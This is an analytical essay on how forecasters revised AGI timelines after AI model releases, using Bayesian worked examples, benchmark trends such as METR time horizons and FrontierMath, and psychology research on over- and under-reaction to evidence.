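According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. An older tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022, partly supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, and superforecasters did so more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

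According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts. In spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

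Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to confirm it, but AI had solved many other open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

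He gives two reasons for his earlier mistakes. At the start of 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates. He also added percentage points to benchmark scores when he should have multiplied the scores. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a slow start can precede very large gains.

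Company leaders usually expected advances sooner than they came. Todd thinks that advances they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. One of the boldest predictions was Anthropic's, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, and that deadline is now near. Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

*AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth and overestimated AI's effect on research. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, the forecasters estimated in an early assessment that this effect had reached only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The AI Futures Project explains that their original estimate of the effect in early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its study of programmers.

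By August they judged that events overall were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in April. They had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison and changed how they graded others, so faster progress doesn't account for all of the increase.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

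Todd scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he had published a case for AGI by 2030. But he reports his misses, and his forecasts for the institute's panel are on record. By his count, three of those fell within his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Both misses concern difficult maths and programming problems, so they may reflect a single mistake about reasoning models.

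His timing matters more than his possible bias. He wrote in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had two months to run. A forecast of 32% is clearly too low as soon as a model scores 40%, but a forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the deadline. Early scoring therefore identifies more of the forecasts that were too low than of those that were too high. This cannot explain misses as large as those on FrontierMath, but a count made in January could be less one-sided.

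### From benchmarks to arrival dates

A forecaster can predict benchmarks well and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, because the arrival date also depends on what score AGI requires. Kokotajlo asked in December whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. From Mythos Preview's three hours, with a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a working month in about 23 months and 100 working years in about 64 months. Two forecasters could therefore predict every METR result correctly but disagree by more than three years about when an Automated Coder will arrive.

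Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than three years too slow, but his GDP forecast was right. The first error did not carry over to the second forecast because large gains in mathematics had not yet made much difference to the economy.

Forecasters who underestimate progress on a benchmark have reason to expect AGI sooner if their date depends on that kind of progress. In July 2022 Lifland moved his AGI median from about 2060 to about 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. The institute's experts have less reason to move their date if they chose 2050 because they expect some occupations to remain difficult for AI, since higher scores in maths and programming are weak evidence about those occupations.

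## When an on-trend release should lengthen a forecast and when it should shorten it

Forecasters both lengthened and shortened their timelines during the five cases. The table puts each revision beside the result that prompted it. None of the main milestones has arrived, so the last column compares the revisions with later evidence about the pace of progress.

| Case | What forecasters expected | What testers measured | How forecasts moved | How the revision looks now |
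|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | Gains mainly from bigger pretraining | o1-preview slightly below METR's trend, o3 well above it | Earlier, by 21 months on Metaculus | Partly right: the faster pace lasted, but the new skills carried over poorly to messy work |
| GPT-5 | For many people, a leap like GPT-4's | A horizon of 2 h 17 min, about on trend | Later: Greenblatt cut his chance of full automation before 2029 from 25% to 15% | Reasonable for 2025, but progress in 2026 was faster than he assumed |
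| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Horizons doubling every 5.5 months | Opus 4.5 near the trend on METR's newer tasks, Opus 4.6 probably ahead of it | Earlier: Kokotajlo's Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Holding up: he has since moved earlier again |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | About 14 AECI points a year | A jump worth three to five months, then the old pace | Earlier: Wiblin counted the jump as three months | Perhaps too small, since METR later found a lasting acceleration |
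| Anthropic's unreleased models | Greenblatt: AI speeding up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Progress at about twice the old pace, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible | Earlier: Lifland's Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 | Too early to tell |

GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 were all roughly on trend, although this became clear for Opus 4.5 only after METR changed its tasks. Some forecasters moved their forecasts later after GPT-5, many people moved theirs earlier after Opus 4.5, and Mythos 5 mostly reassured those who had feared a lasting acceleration.

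The verdicts on the last three rows depend a good deal on METR's November report, which is still disputed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the published version "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam adds that, from June to October, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. He and METR could both be right, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at a different company. But if he is right about research in general, the November revisions went too far.

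### How one release can move two people in opposite directions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI progress is fast, steady or stalled. The probability of an on-trend release is 0.6 if progress is steady. It is 0.3 if progress is fast, because a new model will usually beat the trend, and 0.2 if progress has stalled, because the model will usually fall short.

Anna starts with probabilities of 60% for fast progress, 30% for steady progress and 10% for a stall. Ben gives the same three hypotheses 5%, 25% and 70%. A company then releases an on-trend model. To update, each of them multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by how probable the release would be if that hypothesis were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 100%.

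| | Fast | Steady | Stalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, multiplying | 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Anna, after dividing by 0.38 | 47% | 47% | 5% | 100% |
| Ben, multiplying | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.305 |
| Ben, after dividing by 0.305 | 5% | 49% | 46% | 100% |

To turn this into dates, suppose they also agree that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 80% if progress is fast, 20% if it is steady and 2% if it has stalled, and that the chances by 2040 are 95%, 80% and 20%.

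| | AGI by 2030, before and after | AGI by 2040, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 54%, then 47% | 83%, then 84% |
| Ben | 10%, then 15% | 39%, then 53% |

Anna's median moves later, from before 2030 to after 2030, and Ben's moves earlier, from after 2040 to before 2040. They saw the same model and agreed on what it was evidence for. Both revisions are correct, and they bring the two forecasts closer together.

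Anna's forecast also narrows. She lowers her probability for the years before 2030, and she slightly lowers it for the years after 2040 because the release is also evidence against a stall.

Greenblatt weighed the same two effects in his August 2025 post for Redwood Research and judged the case for later dates stronger. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post moved toward earlier dates. The commenter had believed language models were insufficient and a more brain-like design might bring sudden gains, but now thought it possible that enough research could make language models sufficient.

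#### Why the direction can change

Anna and Ben agreed about how likely an on-trend release was under each hypothesis. Real forecasters often disagree about this, so the same release can lead one to lengthen a forecast and another to shorten it.

Suppose Anna thinks that fast progress will begin only once AI can do most AI research. Until then, a world heading for fast progress looks just like a steady one, so an on-trend release has a probability of 0.6 in both. After the release, her probabilities are 64% for fast, 32% for steady and 4% for stalled. Her chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 54% to 58%, so the release shortens her forecast instead of lengthening it as before. Kokotajlo expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, which is a little like Anna's view because the speed-up would be small at first.

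Ben might also have a different kind of stall in mind. If he expects models to keep improving on tests but remain bad at messy work, an on-trend test score is as likely in his stalled world as in a steady one. If he gives the score a probability of 0.6 in both, he ends at 3%, 26% and 72%, and his chance of AGI by 2040 falls slightly, from 39% to 37%. He has taken the score into account, but he never thought a benchmark could reveal the problem he was worried about. He would learn more from an AI agent running a café at a profit.

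Someone arguing about a launch can therefore make more progress by asking what the other person would have expected to see if they were wrong. It helps if the other person answers before the launch. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, for example, lists predictions for the following year or so, along with proposed changes of view if those predictions failed.

### How much one release says about the pace

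A forecaster may also want to know whether METR's time horizon is doubling every four months or every seven. Over three months, the horizon would grow 1.68-fold at the faster pace and 1.35-fold at the slower one, so the two predictions for the next model differ by only 25%. Measurement error could easily hide that difference, since METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 on its newer tasks ran from 117 to 480 minutes, a fourfold range.

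Over two years, the horizon would grow 64-fold at the faster pace and 11-fold at the slower one. The two predictions would then differ by a factor of six, while a single measurement would be about as uncertain as before.

The likelihood ratios in the next table show how much this matters if the new model lands exactly on the four-month trend. They hold if METR's estimates for the starting model and the new one are each as uncertain as its estimate for GPT-5, with independent errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

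| Time between the two models | Growth if doubling every 4 months | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Likelihood ratio favouring 4 months | Someone who started at 50% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.68 times | 1.35 times | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times | 4.6 | 82% |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | about 460 | over 99% |

The figure of 460 should not be taken literally, because models scatter around a trend for reasons other than measurement error, and the tasks may favour newer models. But the contrast between the rows would remain under fairly large changes to the assumptions.

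A forecaster can lose most of this evidence by comparing each model only with the one before. Eight quarterly releases with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would have a combined ratio of about 2, but she could dismiss each one as noise. She should also compare the latest model with the first in the series.

Mythos 5 is a real example of a single release being weak evidence. If the errors in its score and Mythos Preview's are independent and roughly normal, its small gain favours the old pace over the gentler accelerated slope in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Someone who had put a 50% chance on that acceleration should have lowered it to 39%. The accelerated slope was 1.86 times the old one, close to METR's November estimate of 1.9. If METR is right, the June result shifted forecasts in the wrong direction, though it didn't justify a large shift.

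A long series can establish how fast AI has been improving, but it doesn't show that the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth of the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but its writer expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, once the cheap increases in reinforcement learning ran out.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

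If a forecaster knows that the next model will make her expect AGI sooner, it seems she should expect it sooner already. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined this idea in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He wrote about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the same mathematics applies to the probability of AGI by 2030.

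He points out that the direction of a revision can be predictable. In one of his examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then still hypothetical, will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). She is 80% sure that her estimate will rise, but it would rise by only 8 points, and there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel out.

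A forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average is higher than her current probability, she should raise her probability today.

This also limits how far an expected result can move anyone. By Bayes' rule,

P(AGI by 2030, given the release) ≤ P(AGI by 2030) / P(the release)

because the release cannot have a probability above 1 even if AGI is coming by 2030. Someone who gave an on-trend release a 60% chance can raise her probability of AGI by 2030 by a factor of at most 1.7, for example from 10% to 17%. If she says that the model was just what she expected and then triples her probability, she has made a mistake somewhere. Carlsmith gives the general version, which is that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability of something will later double, or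 more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

A surprising result allows much larger revisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, so the limit would let some of his probabilities rise 25-fold. The group revised its forecast partly by mechanically applying Bayes' rule, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the predicted date later, because growth was typically slower in the futures that matched both figures than in those selected using the November figure alone.

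This method works only if the model's simulations include futures like the real one. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, and discarding most of its simulations won't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but came to no strong conclusions. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so their expectation of 2027 doesn't depend on the filtered model alone.

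#### Runs of revisions in one direction

Carlsmith's rule explains why a run of revisions in the same direction can be a warning sign.

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later three times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. This pattern is weak evidence that he revised too slowly, because six revisions that were each equally likely to go either way would change direction no more than once about 19% of the time. The revisions also concerned different milestones, and some came from corrections to a forecasting model. In the subtitle of *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the group reminded readers that it had told them to expect revisions in both directions.

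A run of forecast revisions in one direction can also come from learning about something that changes slowly. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay compares such a run with financial markets' predictions of interest rates, which seem in hindsight to have repeatedly moved in the same direction. The commenter cites work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson and argues that sensible learning can produce this pattern.

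AI forecasters were in a similar position after 2024. Those unsure whether the faster pace would last had to give some weight to the slower one. As the faster pace continued, they moved their forecasts a little earlier every few months. The drift looks steady in hindsight, but at the time they saw a real chance that the next few models would be weaker than expected and that they would have to move their forecasts later.

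Carlsmith also warns against refusing to change one's mind just to keep one's forecasts consistent. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate for catastrophe by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have thought an increase that large was less than 50% likely. He considered whether new evidence could justify the change, but suspected that the first number had been wrong. A forecaster in that situation should move all the way to the better number at once, even if the revision looks too large for the evidence that prompted it.

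### A later date and a longer wait

A forecast can move to a later date while the expected wait gets shorter. If someone expects AGI in six years, and a year later expects it in five and a half, her forecast date is now six months later, even though her expected wait is six months shorter.

Between December 2024 and January 2026, the Metaculus forecast date for the first general AI moved 22 months later. Thirteen months passed over that period, so the remaining wait grew by only nine months, from 85 to 94.

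Some of this movement is unavoidable. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, so her median is five years away. If a year passes without AGI, she has to spread her probability evenly over the remaining nine years, which puts her median four and a half years away. Her median date is now half a year later and her median wait half a year shorter, though she has learned only that AGI didn't arrive that year. After four such years, her median wait would be three years and her median date two years later than the original.

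She could have predicted these later median dates, but they don't break Carlsmith's rule, because the rule applies to probabilities rather than medians. At the start she gives a 50% chance to AGI within five years, including a 10% chance that it arrives in the first year. After a year without AGI, her probability that it arrives by the original date falls to 44% (40/90). Had AGI arrived in that year, the probability would have risen to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances at the start, is the 50% she began with (0.9 × 44.4% + 0.1 × 100%).

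How fast the median date moves back depends on the shape of the forecast. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the median wait stays the same, so the median date moves back a year every year. If much of the probability is in a long tail, the wait can grow, because each year without transformative AI rules out early arrival dates and leaves the later ones.

Each on-trend release brings models closer to the milestone. If a forecaster is certain of both the trend and the ability required, such a release leaves the forecast date unchanged, and the remaining wait shortens by a month every month. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from GPT-5's level, it would reach a working month in about July 2028, 35 months after GPT-5's release. Starting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would get there in about March 2028, after 23 months. The projected date moved about four months earlier,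 while the wait fell by a year. This comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for the two models.

This explains part of the disagreement over steady progress. Someone who calls another on-trend model a sign that AGI is getting close may mean only that the wait is shorter, which is true even if the forecast date hasn't changed. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Wiblin, Paul Christiano wrote that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". A few years earlier, a forecaster could have ruled out such short waits because models had too far to go even at a fast pace. After years of steady gains, that argument no longer holds, even if no single release was surprising.

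### When to move later, earlier or hardly at all

An on-trend release should lengthen a forecast when the forecaster had given substantial weight to faster progress and expected to see signs of it by the time of the release. Greenblatt met both conditions in August 2025. People who lengthened their forecasts only because they had expected more from a model named GPT-5 had a weaker case, unless the name was a good guide to what fast progress would look like.

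An on-trend release has also become a weaker reason to lengthen a forecast since companies began keeping strong models to themselves, because the public may see an on-trend model even when progress is fast. The probabilities of such a release under fast and steady progress are then more similar, so it provides little evidence about which is happening.

Moving a forecast earlier after an on-trend release is right for someone in Ben's original position, who thought a stall was likely and expected it to show in the measurements. It can also be right for someone who expects an acceleration that isn't due yet. Someone who already trusted the exponential trend has no such reason to move. The trend may well justify an early date, but she already used it to choose hers, so moving earlier each time a release matches it would count the same evidence twice.

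A forecaster who was already confident of steady progress should hardly change their forecast. Suppose Carla initially assigns probabilities of 10% to fast progress, 80% to steady and 10% to stalled, and otherwise agrees with Anna and Ben. After the release, her probabilities are 6%, 91% and 4%. The probability she gives to AGI by 2030 falls from 24% to 23%, and the probability she gives to AGI by 2040 rises from 76% to 79%. Wiblin was in this position with METR's time horizons in July 2026.

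Even so, Carla's forecast is more definite. Her chance that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 has risen from 51% to 56%, although the middle of her forecast has barely changed. Lifland and colleagues reported a similar change in August 2026, when better methods moved their dates only slightly earlier but made the group somewhat more confident. Their much larger revision in November does not mean that the August revision was too small, because METR's report contained new evidence of progress well above the old trend.

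Someone whose starting forecast never took the trend into account would be wrong to barely change it after an on-trend release. The release might prompt a large revision, but most of that revision would be due to earlier models they had failed to count. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz sees many of the November revisions as late corrections of this kind.

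## Why forecasters make too much or too little of one launch

A forecaster can know the rule for revising a probability and still get the size of the revision wrong. In studies using tasks with a known correct answer, people revise too much or too little, depending largely on the kind of evidence they see.

### Experiments on belief revision

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible its writer is.

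*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes an early draft of the experiments. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw results from samples of 3 to 33 spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it does are 1.5^(h − t), where h is the number of heads and t the number of tails, so only the difference between heads and tails matters.

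| Result | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

The students found three heads in a row much more convincing than ten heads out of 17, though both are equally good evidence. On a logarithmic scale, how lopsided the flips were affected their answers nearly six times as much as sample size did, when the two should have counted equally.

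In another of the coin experiments, students knew from the start that a coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads. They then saw five heads and five tails, which is no evidence either way, but their median estimate of that chance fell to 60%. A forecaster could likewise drop a well-supported view after a launch that gave no reason to do so.

In the other experiment, 50 students saw nine heads in 12 spins of a coin and estimated the probability that it was a kind that lands heads 60% of the time rather than a second kind. When the second kind was fair, the correct probability was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the second kind landed heads only 25% of the time, the correct probability was 99.8%, but the median answer was 80%. The students mostly judged how well the result fitted the first kind and neglected how well it fitted the second. Someone who notices that a new model fits fast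 progress makes the same mistake if they don't ask whether it fits steady progress just as well.

Griffin and Tversky published their paper in 1992. In *Decision Under Conflict*, the project's final report, Tversky (1992) says the pattern also appeared in general-knowledge questions and predictions of people's behaviour.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured how strong evidence has to be before people go from overreacting to underreacting. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, with equal chances, and showed them a card from it. The decks contained different mixes of suits, so the evidence from a card could range from nearly worthless to nearly decisive. Participants treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and they underrated strong evidence.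 They went from overrating to underrating at cards that should have moved them from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to participants' answers predicts how people would respond to the earlier example of a model that falls exactly on METR's four-month trend. If the comparison covers three months, a forecaster should move from 50% to 52% in favour of that trend, but the formula predicts that the average participant would move to 54%. If it covers a year, the forecaster should move to 82%, but the average participant would move only to 77%. The same person could therefore overreact to each launch and underreact to the year as a whole.

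Participants also gave too little weight to the number of cards when they saw three at once. When they could buy cards before seeing them, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

Augenblick and colleagues worried that people might behave differently when more money was at stake, so they also examined betting on more than 20,000 sports events and the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news is usually weak evidence, and too little close to it.

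### Accurate forecasters and small revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2022), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 people who answered geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions lasted a median of 81 days. On average, participants made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time. The most accurate forecasters revised more often and by smaller amounts.

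The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. They estimated that a forecaster who typically moved by 10 points would score 0.33, compared with 0.39 for an otherwise similar one who moved by 31.

Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, which needed less correction, so it doesn't follow that everyone should make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with each revision increased by 20–30%, average accuracy improved by 0.3%. If anything, the typical participant had revised slightly too little.

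### How far these results apply to AI timelines

In the coin and card experiments, participants had all the numbers they needed to calculate the right answer. AI forecasters have to guess how likely a result would be under each hypothesis, so what looks like an overreaction may be a correct response to different assumptions.

The tournament was closer to real forecasting, but its questions soon had answers. Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than others at first and gained their advantage as news arrived. Someone who revises an AGI forecast every week may gain much less, because the answer could be many years away and until then nobody can tell her which revisions were mistakes.

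The tendency to overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence appeared among online participants and in two kinds of market, so it probably carries over to AI forecasting, though the exact numbers probably don't. Forecasters can also learn more about their own errors by predicting the next model's test scores, since those questions resolve within months.

Augenblick and colleagues' method for studying markets could also be used to check forecasters before the outcome is known. If a forecaster revises correctly, her forecast should on average move by as much as her uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), and movement is the sum of the squared changes in p.

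One forecast isn't enough for this check. The invented forecaster in the o3 example went from 24% to 40%, then down to 20% when the new skills failed to carry over to messy work. Her movement was 0.16² + 0.20², or about 0.066, while her uncertainty fell by only 0.022. She moved about three times as much as the rule predicts on average, although both revisions were correct given what she knew at the time. But movement much larger than the rule predicts across many separate questions would be a sign of overreaction. The check needs probabilities for fixed dates, so it can't be used on forecasters who publish only a median.

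### Why people make too much of a launch

A model's name can lead people to expect a leap, as GPT-5's did. Wildeford later thought OpenAI should have given that name to o1, which he saw as the closest thing to a real change of method since GPT-4. The models' abilities and release dates would have been the same, but the excitement would have come in 2024, and the model released in August 2025 might have passed as a routine upgrade. Anyone whose forecast would have changed with the names was partly responding to marketing.

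Companies also choose what to show first. Wildeford recalls that o3's results in December 2024 far exceeded expectations, and that the slower public release then seemed underwhelming by comparison. A forecaster who revised after each event would have reacted twice to largely the same technical advance.

First impressions spread quickly because writing one takes an hour, while careful testing takes weeks. Wildeford distrusted some people with early access to GPT-5 because he thought they would praise any model. He also gave little weight to LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, because he thought ordinary voters could no longer tell a good model from a great one.

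He preferred testers with a good record in their own fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematical work with GPT-5, and the election forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find it good at forecasting elections. Their opinions deserve more trust than a stranger's, but they cover only two kinds of work.

Repetition makes one result look like many. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and a test result has a likelihood ratio of 2. She should move to 33%. If she reads about the result in three articles and treats them as independent, she will multiply her odds by 8 and end up at 67%. Few people would do this calculation deliberately, but seeing the same number repeatedly can have a similar effect. Forecasters can avoid this by counting measurements instead of articles, which means tracing each claim to whoever ran the test.

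### Why people make too little of steady progress

Frequent releases divide a large gain into pieces that each look minor. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Gemini 3 Pro scored three or four points above GPT-5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 added another three or four in December. By September 2026, the best score was 17 points above GPT-5's. That is about 70% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in 13 months instead of 29. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5 until it had a model with that score, and had called it GPT-6, many people would probably have seen a dramatic leap.

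Comparing each model with last month's rivals instead of last year's models, as critics of GPT-5 did, has a similar effect. This comparison helps customers decide what to buy, but a small lead over a recent rival can occur at almost any pace of progress.

Percentage scores also hide gains, especially near 0% and 100%. Todd says a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, which nearly matches the S-shaped curves behind the Epoch index. On those curves, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success on the same test by the same factor. Doubling the odds changes a score as follows.

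| Starting score | Score after the odds double |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 96% | 98% |

A chart of raw scores therefore looks flat, then steep, then flat again, even if ability rises steadily throughout. Someone might conclude from the first flat part that the models will never learn the task, or from the last that progress has stalled. The conversion assumes that a test's problems vary in difficulty in the usual way. If the answer key is wrong for the last few problems, a flat score near 100% reflects only those errors.

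### GPT-6 Astra: one launch, several readings

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by ARC Prize the same day, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model.

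ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% score, from the standard harness, as the one to compare with other models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and the best score in March was 0.5%. A forecaster extending that trend should use the standard harness too, because comparing the 99.9% Astra scored with better software to July's 30% would count the software's contribution as progress in the model. The 99.9% score matters more for judging what OpenAI can do with Astra, because a company will use the best software it has.

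Astra also scored about 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest section. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version with 50 problems. These scores are strong evidence of fast progress in mathematics over 14 months, but they do not show how much of that progress came with Astra. The tier also can no longer distinguish Astra from a better model.

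Astra looked ordinary on the Epoch index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 167, about two points above Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 165 for September, so Astra was also about two points above the trend.

These results are compatible because the three tests measure different things. A forecaster who had been extrapolating the Epoch index had little reason to change her dates. One who expected AI to keep failing in unfamiliar environments had a good reason to move her dates earlier, although she should have begun doing so in July, when Opus 5 reached 30%. Someone waiting for an agent that could run a business learned little from any of the tests.

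Much of the immediate argument was about whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it was, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Neither statement is a revised forecast, because someone can reject the label and still expect AGI soon. In October, Todd checked September's FrontierMath scores against his earlier predictions, but he was judging 18 months of progress rather than one launch. When the AI Futures group revised its dates in November, it named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single source.

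### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to write down an expectation before the launch. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress*, Greenblatt (2025) predicted in July 2025 that GPT-5 would have a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours. He started from o3's hour and a half, assumed it would double in the four months between the releases, and lowered the estimate slightly because early reports were unexciting. He said that a horizon above six hours would mean relatively fast progress in 2025, and that a result below trend would be a fairly strong case against such progress coming from rapid gains in reinforcement learning on software engineering.

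Writing the prediction down also exposed a mistake. Greenblatt had first predicted 3.5 hours because he misremembered o3's horizon as two hours. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, 17% below his corrected prediction but 35% below the original. If he hadn't written his prediction down, he might have been more disappointed without noticing that his own error was the reason.

People can still disagree about whether a written prediction came true. One commenter pointed out that excluding spurious failures would raise GPT-5's horizon to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what Greenblatt had predicted. The adjustment may be right, but a forecaster who decides which adjustments to accept after seeing the result can choose the ones that suit her. She should say in advance which figure will count. She may then be committed to a measure that turns out to be poor, so Greenblatt planned to look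 at several.

Writing down how each result would change the forecast also helps. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation before 2029 a 25% chance. She expects a large jump with probability 10%, an on-trend model with probability 60% and a weak one with probability 30%. If she would move to 45% after a jump and stay at 25% after an on-trend model, her forecast has to fall to about 18% after a weak one. If she would also stay at 25% after a weak one, her expected future forecast is 27%, so her forecast should already be 27%.

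A missed prediction may only mean that the predicted event is late. Another commenter recalled that in 2020 one might have expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots, and that by mid-2022, when no such chatbot had appeared, some smart people were wondering whether the models were hitting a wall. Developers solved the remaining problems within months. A forecaster who sets a deadline should therefore give some probability to a short delay.

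Greenblatt's second remedy was to wait until people knew more about GPT-5's abilities. He planned to reassess his forecast two to six weeks after the release, and he published his revision after 13 days. He worried that he had changed his forecast too little during the year and was still relying on "cached beliefs", so he also used the launch as a reminder to look back over several months.

Waiting six weeks does little harm when the milestone is ten years away. If it is one year away, six weeks is more than a tenth of the remaining time, and anyone who has to prepare may need to act on a rough estimate. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a settled answer. METR's higher estimate for GPT-5 came five months after the launch, while both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores were available on the first day. Another release can also arrive before the wait is over, as when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days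 after announcing Mythos Preview.

In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project took a third approach and tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. A schedule makes forecasters consider everything since the last revision, including releases too small to prompt a revision on their own. The group also listed its reasons, so readers could see that METR's new task suite and Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 were separate causes of the change.

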